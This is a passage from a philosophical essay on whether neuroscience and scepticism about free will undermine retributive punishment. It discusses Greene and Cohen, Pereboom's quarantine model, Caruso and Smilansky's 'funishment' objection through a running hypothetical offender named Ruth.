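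Morse answers that the law needs no such assumption, whatever its makers believed. In *Responsibility and Mental Capacity*, Morse (2013) argues that if determinism or something like it is true, compatibilism is the only secure basis for criminal responsibility. This is reasonable, but it means he cannot leave the philosophical problem entirely to philosophers. If the sceptics are right, Ruth can meet every legal test and still not deserve to suffer, so imprisoning her because she deserves it is justified only if compatibilism or libertarianism is true.

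### Whether neuroscience will undermine retribution

Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen agree with Morse that neuroscience does not threaten the law as written, but they think it will change the law by changing people's sense of justice. Retributivists justify punishment on the grounds that wrongdoers deserve it, while consequentialists justify it by its good results, such as deterring crime and containing dangerous people. Greene and Cohen hold that ordinary people are largely retributivists, and that retribution depends on a libertarian idea of free will.

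Greene and Cohen use the imaginary case of Mr Puppet to argue that people care about more than rationality when they assign blame. Scientists chose his genes and arranged every important event of his childhood so that he would become a criminal, and he commits a murder when a drug deal goes wrong. The scientists' method works 95 per cent of the time. Mr Puppet is as rational as other murderers, so he is guilty in law, but Greene and Cohen think most people would pity him more than condemn him. People also want to know whether it was really *him*, or his genes, his circumstances or his brain. Greene and Cohen add that genes, upbringing and chance shape everyone else just as thoroughly, although nobody planned the result.

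Mr Puppet closely resembles Professor Plum in the version where neuroscientists program him at the beginning of his life, and compatibilists can give the same replies. Greene and Cohen also predict that detailed pictures of the brain might persuade many more people than philosophical arguments about causes do. They imagine you watching a film of your own brain as you choose between soup and salad. The neurons for soup light up in red and those for salad in blue, until blue predominates and you order the salad. They think jurors who had grown up with such films would stop asking whether a defendant really deserved to suffer.

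Suppose the jury watches a film like this of Ruth on the night before her planned theft. The neurons that carry her worry about debt gradually overpower those that carry her loyalty to the members. A juror might conclude that neurons took the money and Ruth did not, but might equally conclude that the film shows a person letting greed win. A film of the deluded Ruth would instead show her belief about the poison persisting despite all the evidence against it. The technology might therefore help jurors apply the existing excuses rather than make them give up blame.

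The evidence so far suggests that this is more likely. *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes* (Blakey, 2017) reviews research showing that people blame a mentally ill offender less when someone describes the illness in terms of the brain. In Blakey's own study of 728 theatregoers, a play about the developing brain made people think a young offender less responsible, but not an adult one. Messages that nobody has free will have had much less reliable effects. These results do not refute Greene and Cohen, whose prediction covered a much longer period, but such predictions have a poor record. Schleim notes that in 1852 the scientist Carl Vogt was already arguing that there is no free will, and therefore no responsibility of the kind that criminal justice assumes. Greene and Cohen's article is now 22 years old, and *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* still describes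 the links between the two as "far from convincing".

Greene and Cohen also recommend the change, whether or not it happens by itself. They compare our belief in desert to our sense that space is flat, which serves us well in a grocery store but not when we launch a spacecraft. Similarly, we might go on resenting our neighbours but set resentment aside when we write criminal laws. They would still excuse children, people with severe mental illness and people acting under serious threats, partly because the law cannot deter such people. So all three Ruths would receive the same verdicts. Only the sentence for the planned theft would change, because the judge would ask what punishment would do the most good instead of what Ruth deserved.

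### Souls and damaged brains

Greene and Cohen think that retribution also draws on an unspoken belief in souls. They quote Jonathan Pincus, an expert on violent crime, who compared the will to a composer and the brain to an orchestra. A poor performance may be the fault of either. On this view, Ruth's soul may be honest while her sick brain gives it false information about poison. A physicalist also excuses her, but only because her illness took away her ability to respond to the facts.

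The two approaches can lead to different verdicts when a brain is unusual but works well enough. Suppose a scan of the Ruth who planned her theft shows reduced activity in an area that helps to control impulses. Yet she waited a month, hid her tracks and would have called off the theft if an auditor had arrived. Someone who thinks like Pincus may attribute part of what she did to her brain. Morse calls this the "fundamental psycholegal error", the belief that finding a cause of someone's behaviour excuses it. Every action has causes in the brain, so if such causes were an excuse, nobody would be guilty of anything.

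A dualist can avoid this by saying that Ruth's soul was able to resist her brain. The dualist then has to say how strong an impulse a soul can resist, and the only way to measure that is to watch what people do in similar circumstances, which is how courts already judge people's capacities. Belief in souls may also influence blame less than Greene and Cohen suppose. In the experiment by Monroe, Dillon and Malle, volunteers' beliefs about whether an agent had a soul did not help predict how much they blamed it.

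Belief in a soul makes more difference if the person changes a great deal after the crime. Suppose that ten years after the theft, an injury destroys Ruth's memories and gives her an entirely new personality. Some physicalists would say that the woman who deserved punishment no longer exists. A substance dualist can say that Ruth has the same soul, so she is the same person and still deserves the punishment. Someone who expects God to judge souls after death may also be content to leave retribution to him and let human courts concentrate on protecting the public. Greene and Cohen would not let judges use any of these beliefs, because a public institution in a society with many religions should rely only on facts that everyone can check.

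### The quarantine model

Greene and Cohen justify punishment by its results. Pereboom agrees that scepticism about free will permits this, but he objects on moral grounds that it might justify penalties that are much too severe, or framing an innocent person after a series of unsolved crimes. It can also mean seriously harming some people just to benefit others. Greene and Cohen reply that such practices would never make a real society happier. Pereboom prefers a justification that would rule them out more directly.

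He compares dangerous criminals to people who carry dangerous diseases. A carrier may not be responsible for his infection in any sense, yet we think it permissible to isolate him in order to protect others. If so, Pereboom argues, the state may detain a dangerous criminal even if nobody deserves to be punished. The justification is the right to defend oneself and others, and it limits what the state may do:

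- The state may use only the least harm that will give the public adequate protection.
- Less dangerous people call for milder measures, and monitoring may be enough for some minor crimes.
- The state should try to rehabilitate those it detains, just as doctors should try to cure patients in quarantine.
- If someone can never safely be released, the state may not make his life any more miserable than safety requires.

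Caruso sets this within a wider theory of public health. Quarantine is needed only when efforts to prevent an outbreak have failed, so he thinks criminal justice should mainly try to prevent crime by reducing poverty, injustice, addiction and untreated mental illness. Studies he cites found that about 20 per cent of prisoners in the United States had a serious mental illness, and that jails and prisons held about three times as many severely mentally ill people as psychiatric institutions. He would end long-term solitary confinement at once. He would allow no more than a fine for driving past a stop sign, although he accepts Neil Levy's suggestion that repeat offenders might eventually lose their licences.

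The Ruth who planned her theft would probably not go to prison under this system, though theft in England now carries a maximum sentence of seven years. She threatens people's money but not their lives, so the state could require her to repay what she took and bar her from handling other people's accounts. The Ruth whose son was in danger needs no restraint. The deluded Ruth needs treatment, and her detention would resemble what now follows an insanity verdict. In that sense, sceptics want to treat every offender more as we already treat those we excuse, while still reasoning with those who can reason.

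Many compatibilists object that how dangerous people are may not match how serious their wrongdoing was. A man who murders the one relative he has always hated may pose no danger to anyone else, while a thief may be certain to steal again. If danger alone sets the limits, the murderer might go free. Caruso presents it as an advantage that the response is only as harsh as the danger warrants, but the victim's relatives may feel that the state is treating his death as unimportant. A sceptic can reply that the state can publicly condemn the murder, support the family and keep watch on the murderer without treating his suffering as an end in itself. Whether this would be enough for the victims is partly a question about what the murderer deserves.

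Another worry is about people who have done nothing wrong. We quarantine carriers before they infect anyone, so it seems the state could detain Ruth before the theft if a test showed that she was going to commit it. Caruso's answer would have to rely on the value he gives to autonomy. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to limit a person's liberty, and requires the least restrictive measure that will work. These requirements protect people when predictions are poor or the threatened harm is small, but they offer less protection if a reliable test shows that someone is about to kill.

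Morse has a simpler reason not to detain her. He says that even a prediction of violence that is certain does not normally justify detention, because the law presumes that responsible people should be at liberty. The US Supreme Court has allowed exceptions. In 1987 it let judges hold especially dangerous defendants before trial, and in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) it let Kansas confine a man who had served his sentence because he might commit sexual violence. So belief in responsibility does not always prevent preventive detention. But someone who holds that Ruth can still decide not to steal has a reason to wait, whereas a sceptic can appeal only to the value of liberty.

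### Smilansky's objection

Saul Smilansky, who shares the sceptics' doubts about libertarian free will, thinks that they could not put their principles into practice. Vilhauer, who thinks the problem can be solved, sets out the argument in *Deontology and Deterrence for Free Will Deniers*. Sceptics must accept that law and order requires some system of punishment. Since criminals do not deserve punishment, punishing them is unjust, and the state owes them compensation in proportion to this great injustice. But then punishment will no longer deter people, and may even become a reason to commit crimes. *Hard Determinism and Punishment* calls the result "funishment", and argues that it makes hard determinism impossible to put into practice.

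Compensating people for detention could remove its deterrent effect. Suppose Ruth could steal £20,000 with an even chance of escaping. If the police catch her, she must return the money and go into detention, which she would find as bad as losing £30,000. On average she stands to gain £10,000 and lose £15,000, so stealing is not worth the risk. Now suppose the state makes detention more comfortable, and she values the comforts at £*C*. Her average loss falls to half of £(30,000 − *C*), so stealing becomes worth the risk once the comforts are worth more than £10,000 to her, which is only a third of what would fully compensate her.

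The sceptic can deny that the state owes so much. We give people in quarantine food, medicine and company, and perhaps their lost wages, but we do not try to make them glad that they fell ill. If self-defence justifies detaining Ruth, the state does not wrong her and has no great injustice to make up for. It owes her decent conditions and a serious effort to help her return to ordinary life. She would still lose her freedom, which most people would give up a great deal to keep. Smilansky answers that even a move towards funishment would considerably weaken deterrence. That may be so, but the size of the effect is an empirical question, and his argument does not show that humane detention could not deter enough people.

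Sceptics can also point out that Ruth knew the law and had a fair chance to obey it. Even if she deserves nothing, this seems to give her less to complain about when she is detained than someone who caught a disease by accident. But compatibilists give almost the same reason for saying she deserves blame. A sceptic who uses this reply has to explain why a fair chance to avoid detention is enough to reduce what the state owes her, but not enough to make her deserve to suffer.

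The quarantine model has a problem with deterrence even if nobody receives compensation. If Ruth is no longer dangerous once she has lost her post, the state has no reason to detain her, and other treasurers will notice that she goes free. Pereboom cannot easily justify detaining her to deter them, because he objects to harming people for the benefit of others. Michael Corrado has proposed a different system, "corrections", which also assumes that nobody deserves punishment. According to Lemos's *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections*, Corrado designed it to avoid what he sees as flaws in the quarantine model and argues that rational, informed people would prefer it.

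In later work Smilansky calls acting on the denial of free will irresponsible and "a dangerous gamble". His worry is reasonable if the change is sudden, since nobody has tried to run a whole country's courts without the idea of desert. But keeping the present system is also risky, because if the sceptics are right, it makes many people suffer who do not deserve it. A state can also reduce the risk of change by trying one reform at a time, starting with minor crimes. Compatibilists and libertarians could support many of these reforms, since someone who thinks Ruth deserves a year in prison for her planned theft can still believe that no thief deserves to spend that year in solitary confinement.
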